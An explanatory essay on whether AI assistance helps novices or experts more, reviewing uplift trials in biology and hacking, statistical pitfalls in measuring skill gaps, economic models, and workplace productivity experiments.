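# Does AI help novices or experts more in biology and hacking?

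## What it means for AI to help novices more than experts

AI chatbots can explain laboratory techniques, find flaws in software and answer follow-up questions. Biologists and security professionals use them for legitimate work, but the same help could reach someone who wants to grow a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. Governments and AI companies have spent several years trying to measure how much difference that help would make. Much depends on whether it is more useful to people who know little about the task or to people who are already good at it.

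AI has a *levelling* effect when it helps less skilled people more, narrowing the gap between them and skilled people, and an *amplifying* effect when it helps skilled people more, widening that gap. The distinction matters for safety because there are far more unskilled people, but skilled people start much closer to being able to do damage.

Researchers can read the same results as AI narrowing or widening the gap between novices and experts, depending on how they calculate the gap. The terms "novice" and "expert" also refer to quite different people in different studies.

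### Uplift and the control group

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than comparable people do without it. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with AI or to a control group without it, as in a drug trial, and compare the results. Random assignment is important because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more able, so simply comparing users with non-users could overstate AI's effect.

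The control group can usually use the internet, because a real attacker already has search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. A chatbot that repeats what a search would have found adds nothing. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, therefore count only the gain over public tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; a language model is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) An earlier study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, used the same standard.

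Keeping AI out of an internet-only control group has become difficult because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, warns that these summaries can contaminate a control group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had their control group use a plain search tab without the summaries. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of their 76 control participants still reported using some. When control participants use AI, uplift tends to look smaller than it is. But strict blocking means comparing AI users with people on a version of the internet that fewer and fewer people use.

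In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials, one of whom said that a control is "always relative to something". An uplift figure is therefore specific to the model, the participants, the task and the assumption about what they would have used instead. Paskov and colleagues also call "uplift" a misnomer, since some trials find that AI access brings no improvement.

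Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the US research institute RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute limits it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

### Who counts as a novice, and who as an expert

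A novice is a person with little or no training in the task. Zhang and colleagues gave written biology questions to ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science, who are close to ordinary members of the public. They gave the coding tasks to 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program. Both groups counted as biology novices.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a real laboratory and admitted anyone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial's novices could therefore include biology students with little lab experience.

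Gupta and colleagues set a minimum as well as a maximum. For their biological scenario, participants needed at least one college-level course in the life sciences but could not have finished a degree in them. Compare the people whom Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had in mind when it set a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which it would apply stronger safeguards. The threshold concerned help to people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". A biology graduate fits that description and is too well trained for the study by Gupta and colleagues. (The wording comes from an older edition of the company's policy; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through several revisions since.)

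A biologist working outside their own field is not clearly a novice or an expert. Someone with a doctorate in plant genetics may never have grown a virus, but they know how to keep a sample clean and can tell when a result looks wrong. It is safer to call such a person "PhD-level" and keep "expert" for people with training and practice in the task itself.

Studies do not always compare novices with people who are expert in the task being tested. OpenAI's 50 experts were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, but we can infer little from that about how many had worked on the particular problems in the test. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), on a hacking trial for the UK government, compared novices with "technical participants" because the trial was about attackers below expert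 level. Even if novices gained more from AI than that group, they might not gain more than professional hackers.

Skill at using AI is different from skill at the task. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a person who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in AI use before the trial. Researchers also can't recruit actual terrorists or criminals, so they study students and professionals, who have different motives and less at stake.

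### The same results, read two ways

In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices and 40% of experts complete a task without AI, and 15% of novices and 60% of experts complete it with AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio gain | Point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 15% | 3 times | 10 points |
| Experts | 40% | 60% | 1.5 times | 20 points |
| Gap, as a ratio | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 | | |
| Gap, as a difference | 35 points | 45 points | | |

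The ratio gain is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Novices' success rate tripled while experts' rose by half, so experts went from succeeding eight times as often as novices to four times as often, which is levelling. The point gain is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, in percentage points. Experts gained twice as many points as novices, and the gap between them grew from 35 points to 45, which is amplifying.

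Both calculations are correct. The ratio is the factor by which a typical person's chance of success grew. The point gain is the number of extra successes per hundred people, which is ten for the novices and twenty for the experts. If a report gives only one of these measures, readers also need the starting rates to work out the other.

Which group a ratio favours can also depend on whether it counts successes or failures. In the example, the novices' failure rate falls from 95% to 85%, a drop of about a tenth, while the experts' falls from 60% to 40%, a drop of a third, so the ratio of failure rates favours the experts. Statisticians often avoid this problem by using the odds ratio, which compares successes per failure and is equally strong whichever is counted. Here it is about 3.35 for novices and 2.25 for experts. The odds ratio also tends to be larger than the plain ratio of success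 rates. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

Who benefits more can also depend on a threshold. If the task only matters once a person has at least a 50% chance of success, AI lifts the experts over the threshold, while the novices stay far below it even though their chance triples. If the threshold is 10%, AI lifts the novices over it, and the experts were already above it without AI. Gupta and colleagues use a different kind of threshold, calling uplift "material" only if it is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the scoring scale. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise from 5% to 15% is just large enough, while a rise from 2% to 8% is not, although it is a fourfold gain.

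A group's success rate can also differ from each member's chance of success. If 15% of novices succeed, each might have a 15% chance, or 15 in every 100 might succeed nearly every time. A threshold applied to the group's average would miss those 15.

### When a task is too hard or too easy

Measuring gains as ratios tends to favour novices because they start lower. Novices who start at 5% could in principle improve twentyfold, while experts who start at 40% can improve two and a half times at most.

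A test limits measured gains most when there is a *ceiling effect*, meaning that a group already does so well that the test has almost no room to record an improvement. Experts who succeed 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. AI might halve the time they need while barely changing their success rate.

A *floor effect* is the reverse: the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without help. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed the core sequence of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against a modest benefit. When they split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had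 a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This partial progress is worth taking seriously, but nearly everyone in both groups still failed to complete the core sequence.

Aguirre and colleagues had the same problem with attack chains, the sequences of steps that take an intruder from first access to final goal. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so only the easiest one left much room for a difference between groups. On that chain, novices gained 18 percentage points from AI and technical participants gained 5. The researchers connect this with the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, but they describe the evidence as limited.

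The difficulty of the task alone can therefore determine whether AI appears to help novices or experts more. If the task is very hard, novices score near zero even with AI, so only experts can show gains and AI appears to widen the skill gap. AI appears to narrow the gap on an easy task, because experts already score near the maximum without it and only novices have room to improve. Results from one difficulty level are therefore an unreliable guide to results at others.

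### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "novice uplift" can refer to three different claims: that novices gain the most from AI, that novices with AI perform at expert level, or that novices with AI can do serious harm. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its models to be capable of novice uplift soon, which a reader could take in any of these senses.

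To show that novices gain most, a study needs four groups: novices with and without AI, and experts with and without AI. OpenAI's early biology study had all four, with PhD biologists as the experts and students as the less skilled group. Hong and colleagues tested no experts. Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts, but not from experts using AI. Practical difficulties partly explain these gaps. Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped run the laboratory trial. He points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success in novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that expert uplift matters more for catastrophic risk and will come first. If that is right, the group that matters more is the one researchers have less data on.

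With AI, novices can reach expert level even if experts gain more from it. Suppose AI raises novices' scores from 30% to 50% and experts' from 40% to 80%. The novices now beat an unaided expert, but the experts gained more, both in percentage points and proportionally. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one of these, a test of practical virology knowledge, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the study's longest tasks. Both groups got most of the questions wrong, so the novices were still far from mastery even though they outscored the experts.

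Expert-level advice is also different from expert-level performance. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, specialists judged that 69% of the AI-assisted work they rated in the chemical scenario contained instruction that was expert-level or better. Yet the AI-assisted participants' chemical plans showed no material uplift over those of people with only the internet. Of the four domains, only the radiological one showed material uplift.

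Causing *serious harm* takes more than a high score on a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they tested the tasks separately, so even a novice who completed every task would not have shown that they could carry out a whole project alone.

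A person might also become dangerous while learning very little, because an AI agent uses tools to carry out many of the steps that a chatbot would leave to the person. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made hacking capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people with no special expertise.

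## Why AI help could favour the less skilled or the more skilled

The simplest reason to expect AI to help novices more is that it supplies knowledge that novices lack and experts already have. Suppose a novice can solve the easiest 30% of the problems in a task, an expert the easiest 80%, and a chatbot the easiest 60%. Using the chatbot doubles the novice's success rate to 60%, while the expert's stays at 80%.

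That reasoning no longer holds once AI knows more than the expert. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models a job as two tasks and assumes that people hand a task to AI only when it is better at the task than they are. In one version of the model, a person's output is the square root of their two skill levels multiplied together. An expert with a skill of 4 at both tasks therefore produces 4, and a novice with a skill of 1 at both produces 1. If AI reaches level 4 at the first task, the novice's output doubles to 2 and the expert's stays the same, so the gap falls from 3 to 2. If AI reaches level 16, both people use it, the novice produces 4 and the expert 8, and the gap grows to 4. It grows because the expert is still better at the task that AI can't do, and that skill now adds more to output. The ratio of their outputs, however, falls from 4 to 1 to 2 to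 1 and stays there. An experiment that finds that today's AI narrows the gap could therefore find that a later model widens it.

Experts can also have gaps in their skills. A virologist who can't program might gain more from an AI that writes code than a student who programs well but has never worked in a laboratory. In the model, whoever is weaker at the automated task gains first, even if that person is more productive overall.

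### Asking good questions and spotting bad answers

The main argument that AI amplifies existing skill is that people need skill to get good help from it and to use that help. Getting the best help a model can give, called elicitation, requires good questions, context and tools. An expert knows which details matter and is more likely to notice when an answer is wrong.

Untrained people can do badly even with help from a capable model, as a study in medicine shows. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, which was worse than a control group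 who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge.

Part of the drop occurred because participants didn't always get the right answer out of the chatbots. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. But participants also failed to pick out the right answer when a chatbot suggested it. About 34% of the conditions that the chatbots suggested were correct, and the participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%.

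This is strong evidence that novices can waste good advice, but the trial included no doctors, so we can't tell from it whether experts would have wasted less. Bean and colleagues cite another study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

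People can spot an AI's errors more easily when they later learn the correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with AI assistants, some of which always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the consistently wrong assistants 21% of the time and the consistently right ones 67% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the wrong assistants 48% of the time and the right ones 38%. Assistants that argued for the truth had an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their position. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of their own to resist a persuasive mistake, although confidence isn't the same as expertise.

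Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI.

Scepticism about AI can even be a disadvantage. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored, all making teaching decisions with AI advice. The novices followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong, but it was usually right and their overall accuracy rose. The tutors sometimes rejected correct advice. Expert judgement therefore helps most where AI often makes mistakes, and can reduce accuracy where AI is more reliable than the expert.

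### Why advisers and agents benefit different people

The most developed economic theory of who gains from AI, set out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that does the work. In the model, people differ in knowledge and problems differ in difficulty, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Every difficulty is equally likely, and a person solves a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so someone at 0.6 solves 60% of problems alone.

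People who get stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, but each question uses up a fixed share of the helper's time. Companies therefore put less knowledgeable people on routine work and keep the most knowledgeable free to answer questions. Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this model, assuming that the agents all have the same level of knowledge and that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. They consider both *non-autonomous* AI, which can only advise, like a chatbot, and *autonomous* AI, which can also do the routine work.

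Non-autonomous AI tends to help the least knowledgeable people most, because it gives them advice at almost no cost and can't compete with them for routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain less, and may lose, because AI competes with them as an adviser and can't take on routine work for them.

Autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people most because they can direct many agents. The gain from directing agents depends on how much more the person knows than the agents do. Suppose that each agent can solve half of its problems and that answering a question takes half of a person's available time. One person can then support four agents with one problem each, which will send two questions on average. Without help, the agents would solve two of the four problems. With help from an expert who can solve 90% of problems, they would solve 3.6. The expert therefore adds 1.6 solved problems,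 compared with 0.9 from working alone. A person who can solve 60% of problems would add only 0.4 and would do better to work alone, solving 0.6.

The least knowledgeable people can also gain from autonomous AI, but only if it is good enough. AI competes with them for routine work and can draw the best human advisers away from them. Experts always gain in the main version of the model, which assumes that advising takes little enough time and that some problems remain too hard for AI. But if AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose.

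We should be careful applying this to misuse, because Ide and Talamàs are mostly explaining wages. Someone trying to break into a network doesn't become less capable because AI agents compete for office jobs. An unskilled user could still run an autonomous agent and get whatever it can achieve alone. The model also assumes that asking for advice takes no skill and that an adviser gives either the right solution or none. Its finding that chatbots narrow the gap between less and more skilled people could therefore weaken if users ask poor questions or miss errors in the answers.

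If an agent can do the whole task, the user's skill may hardly matter. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this idea mathematically. It assumes that people give too much weight to AI advice that repeats what they already know, because they treat it as independent confirmation. Under that assumption, once AI is capable enough, it does better alone than the person does with or without it. If the AI and the person have largely the same information, this happens as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. We should then expect AI to overtake novices before experts, so for a time experts might still improve on an agent's work while novices don't.

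### A task as a chain of ten steps

A serious attack usually involves many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production with this property. Kremer named the theory after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. In the theory's simplest form, the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. Kremer also assumed that several less skilled workers can't substitute for one highly skilled worker.

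In a hypothetical task with ten steps, AI raises a novice's chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.7 and an expert's from 0.9 to 0.95.

| | Each step, without AI | Each step, with AI | Whole task, without AI | Whole task, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 70% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Expert | 90% | 95% | 35% | 60% |

With AI, the novice gains 20 percentage points on each step and the expert gains 5, but on the whole task the novice gains less than 3 points and the expert gains 25. This is because a person needs about a 93% chance of success on each step to have an even chance of finishing all ten. The novice's chance of finishing still grows by a far larger ratio, about 29 times against 1.7. Measured in percentage points, though, AI narrows the gap between them on each step and widens it on the whole task. A study that tests steps separately could therefore mislead readers about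 who gains more on the whole task.

Now suppose that the novice's chance at one step stays at 0.1 whatever the AI does, perhaps because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by doing. Even if AI made the other nine steps certain, the novice would complete the whole task only 10% of the time. With the other nine at 0.7, the figure is 0.4%. Doubling the chance at the difficult step would double the chance of finishing, and that adds more percentage points as the other steps improve. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that automating some tasks at work likewise raises the value of the bottlenecks that remain, and that people can spend the time they save on those bottlenecks. A novice who gets quick help with nine steps has more time to practise the tenth, so the chance of success there may rise above 0.1.

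### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the success rates in the table assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a person's success at one step is unrelated to their success at the next. But people who do well at one step often do well at others, and then the calculation understates how many people finish. Suppose half of the novices with AI succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average is still 70%, but about 17% of the group would finish, six times the figure in the table. Nearly all of those who finish would come from the more capable half.

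Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of finishing the whole task. Work that barely passes one step can cause trouble in a later one, and researchers will miss this if they test each step with fresh materials. The 10% limit holds however the steps depend on one another, because people can't finish the whole task more often than they complete its hardest step.

Repeated attempts change the result much more. Suppose people can tell when a step has failed and can try it up to three times, with the same chance of success each time. The novice's chance of finishing rises from 26% without AI to 76% with it, while the expert's rises from 99% to 99.9%, so the novice gains far more percentage points. Even the step that AI can't help with becomes less of an obstacle, since three attempts raise the novice's chance of completing it from 10% to 27%.

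People's ability to detect errors and try again is therefore at least as important as how much AI helps at each step. Software often shows a failure within seconds, and another attempt takes little time or money. In a laboratory, a mistake may not show for days and can waste materials. In a version of Kremer's model where workers discard defective items before doing more work on them, the most skilled people should do the last steps, because a mistake there destroys the most value. Retrying also does little for someone who repeats a mistake because they have misunderstood the problem.

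AI agents leave users with fewer steps to do themselves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models companies that let AI carry out several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last result. Longer chains save human effort but are more likely to fail. Small improvements in AI may change little until it is reliable enough to make longer chains worthwhile, and then the way people work can change suddenly. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% finishes it 90% of the time. The user still has to set the goal and recognise whether the agent achieved it. A physical step in the middle breaks the chain, because someone has to do it by hand.

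### What each explanation predicts

If AI mainly helps by supplying knowledge, the people who know least about a subject should gain most, and experts should gain little until AI can supply knowledge they lack. The benefit should also shrink if the control group receives a good written guide to the task.

If elicitation is the main obstacle, novices should do much better with questions written by an expert. Training in how to use AI should help too, and help novices more than experts. Hong and colleagues trained all the participants in their laboratory trial, so the trial couldn't measure how much difference the training made.

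Researchers can plant mistakes in the AI's advice to test whether experts gain more because they are better at spotting errors. If so, the mistakes should harm novices more, and the difference between the two groups should shrink when everyone gets quick, reliable feedback.

AI could narrow the gap between novices and experts by giving novices knowledge or by doing the work itself as an agent, and a simple comparison of scores might not show which. Researchers can tell the two apart by running the agent without a user. If it does as well alone as it does with a novice or an expert, the user's skill isn't contributing much. If experts get much better results from the same agent than novices do, skill still matters, and researchers can look at where the experts stepped in.

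The O-ring account predicts that novices will improve on many steps but few will finish the whole task, and that help with the weakest step will matter more than the same help with any other step. It also predicts that novices will gain more percentage points on whole tasks than experts in fields where people can see their mistakes and easily try again. Experts should gain more where mistakes stay hidden or attempts are hard to repeat, unless the task is so difficult that even they almost always fail.

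## Productivity experiments in ordinary work

Much of the expectation that AI helps novices most comes from experiments in ordinary jobs. Three studies that first appeared in 2023, of customer support, professional writing and management consulting, all found that less skilled workers gained most. Later studies of small businesses and programmers have had less consistent results. Nearly everyone in these studies already did the work for a living, so the less skilled workers were weaker or newer than their colleagues, not untrained.

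### Support agents who learned from AI

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents working for a business software company. During customer chats, an AI assistant built on a GPT model suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

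The economists had ranked the agents beforehand on speed, share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction. With the assistant, the lowest-ranked fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, or about half an issue more. The top fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. AI therefore narrowed the gap in output, both as a ratio and as a difference. It also helped new staff catch up faster. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents who had no assistant and more than six months' experience.

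Several findings fit the idea that the assistant supplied knowledge that weaker agents lacked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on relatively rare problems, which agents had had little chance to learn about. Weaker agents' messages also became more like those of stronger agents. When software failures cut off the suggestions, agents who had been using them still did better than before they had the assistant, so they had apparently learned something. The best agents had less to learn from the assistant because the company trained it on their conversations.

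Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could have distorted the comparison. But in a pilot, the company gave the assistant to about half of roughly 50 agents, chosen at random, and the estimates from the pilot were similar. The pilot began in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so this is evidence about a very early model.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with support agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. At the start of each chat, the AI drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents with poor customer ratings before the experiment improved most, in both ratings and speed. With AI, the top fifth of agents saw their ratings fall, and their customers came back with the same problem more often. These agents were more sceptical of the suggestions than others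 and used them less, so blind trust probably doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues think the AI disrupted the agents' routine of handling several chats at once, because it led them to spend longer away from each customer.

Averaged over all agents, the assistant made customers happier but had no significant effect on how many returned with the same problem within three days. Higher ratings for a piece of work are therefore weak evidence that the work succeeds more often, and only success would matter in a dangerous project. The experiment also seems to date from around the start of 2024, so it is a better guide to the models of that time than to current ones.

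### Handing in the AI's work

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases, reports and delicate emails. Half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

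People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two grade points from ChatGPT and saved about ten minutes. People who had done well saved about the same amount of time, but their grades didn't change. ChatGPT therefore narrowed the gap in grades but not in speed. The correlation between a person's two grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 with ChatGPT. For people who used ChatGPT, the first grade was a poor predictor of the second.

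The gap narrowed for a different reason than in the call centre. Most ChatGPT users pasted in its text and changed little or nothing, and their grades were no higher than those of unedited ChatGPT output. Their own skill hardly mattered because ChatGPT did the task. We would expect this pattern from a capable agent, but an ordinary chatbot produced it because a single prompt could describe the whole task. Noy and Zhang point out that their tasks also required no precise facts and no knowledge of a particular company. They expected people's own skills to matter more in real jobs.

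### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4, the leading model of spring 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They describe AI's abilities as having a jagged edge because AI may do one task well and another badly, even when the two look equally hard to a person. They therefore gave about half of the consultants tasks that GPT-4 could do and the other half a task that it tended to get wrong.

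The 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities involved inventing a new shoe and planning how to sell it. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of them, worked about 25% faster and received grades more than 30% higher than consultants without it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, consultants in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%.

Those two figures probably exaggerate the levelling. They seem to compare consultants' scores with AI to their scores on the earlier test, and anyone who did badly on that test through bad luck would tend to improve anyway. Scoring one point higher on the test also predicted scoring only about 0.17 points higher on the main tasks. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing ChatGPT users with control participants who had started from the same grade, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for it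 and found little sign of it.

In the task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, consultants recommended which of a company's brands had the most potential. The right answer depended on details in notes from staff interviews, although the company's spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations, including the wrong ones, more coherent and persuasive.

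These consultants were highly selected professionals working on a familiar kind of problem, and many still relied on the AI and got the wrong answer. A current model might well solve this case, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues used only one task of this kind. But people will face the same difficulty whenever they can't tell that a task is beyond the model.

The introduction to prompting raised quality slightly on the shoe tasks but may have lowered accuracy on the brand task, which is some evidence against the idea that training in AI use reliably helps. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a controlled experiment in education, where light training and structured guidance narrowed the differences between users without lowering their average performance. One possible explanation for the different results is that training makes people use AI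 more, which helps them only when the AI is right.

### Small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case of AI helping stronger performers and harming weaker ones. The trial gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant that offered business advice over WhatsApp and the other half a standard business guide, then tracked their revenue and profits.

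On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while owners above the median may have done about 15% better, though the 95% confidence interval for that gain just includes zero. There is stronger evidence that the effect differed between the groups, since a difference this large would arise by chance only a little over 1% of the time if the assistant had affected both equally.

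Otis and colleagues first thought the weaker group had asked for help with harder problems. They abandoned that explanation in the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, after finding that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. They now think the groups differed in which advice they acted on. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* reports that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or paying for advertising. Stronger owners more often chose suggestions that suited their business, such as finding a backup power source for blackouts or selling gaming accessories in an internet café.

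This looks like the problem members of the public had in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, where the chatbot often suggested the right condition but the user failed to pick it out. But the researchers sorted the Kenyan owners by business earnings, which aren't quite the same as skill. A poorer business may have less money to carry out the better suggestions, or be less able to survive a failed price cut. The explanation changed between versions, which is another reason to treat the current one as a good guess.

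### Programmers, before and after agents

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers working on software projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When allowed AI, most developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster.

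The trial included no novices, so it can't show whether they would have gained more. But some of its details hint that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. Developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge of the project they had built up over years. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues thought the same tools might well speed up people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

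Experts' results improved with newer tools. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were using agents that could write and test code on their own. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). Another 47 developers, who were new to the research, took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

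Neither result rules out zero effect, but the real savings were probably larger than estimated. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would help most. METR considers its estimates unreliable and is redesigning the study.

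If the improvement is real, some of the same experts went from losing time with AI to saving it within about a year. The model by Benzell and Myers would predict this, since experts in it start to gain once AI becomes better than they are at part of the job. The improvement would also suggest that "the best workers gain nothing", a fair summary of the call-centre results, may have been true mainly of early AI models.

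A much larger study of programmers found that AI widened the gap between senior and early-career developers. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. In the United States, newcomers to the site used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%. But the researchers estimate that AI raised contributions by 6.2% for senior developers and 3.6% overall, at the average rate of AI use among American developers at the end of 2024. They found no significant gain for early-career developers.

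Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. Their study wasn't an experiment. It compared each developer's output at different times, and a developer might start using AI just as they take on a busier project. Counting contributions also doesn't measure their quality, and would miss a beginner who used AI to finish something they couldn't have written alone. The data end in 2024, before coding agents became common.

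In short programming exercises, AI has tended to help less experienced people more. Becker and colleagues describe one exercise in which people with an AI assistant wrote a basic web server 56% faster, and they list it among the studies where less experienced workers benefited more. The exercise came with automatic tests, so participants could see at once whether their code worked. A contribution to a large project has to pass tests, fit with a million lines of existing code and satisfy other developers.

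### What separates the results

Four features of the work seem to explain most of the disagreement: whether the AI can do the task, how easily people can check its answers, how much they have to choose among its suggestions, and whether it can provide information that skilled people don't already have.

| Work | What the person does with the AI's output | How errors come to light | Who gained more |
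|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Uses, edits or ignores a suggested reply | The customer responds during the chat | Weaker and newer agents |
| Short writing tasks (Noy and Zhang) | Submits it, often unedited | Few factual errors to make | Weaker writers, in quality only |
| Inventing and marketing a shoe (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | Edits and submits it | No single right answer | Weaker consultants, probably |
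| Running a small business (Otis and colleagues) | Chooses among many suggestions and carries them out | Profits change over weeks or months | Stronger businesses |
| Open-source programming (Daniotti and colleagues) | Reviews it and fits it into existing code | Some in tests, others much later | Senior developers |

The consulting study provides the best evidence that the AI's abilities matter. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned people from the same company, with the same model, to the two kinds of task, and GPT-4 improved the work on one kind and made it worse on the other. They didn't deliberately vary how much consultants had to choose or check, so we can't tell from the experiment how important those were.

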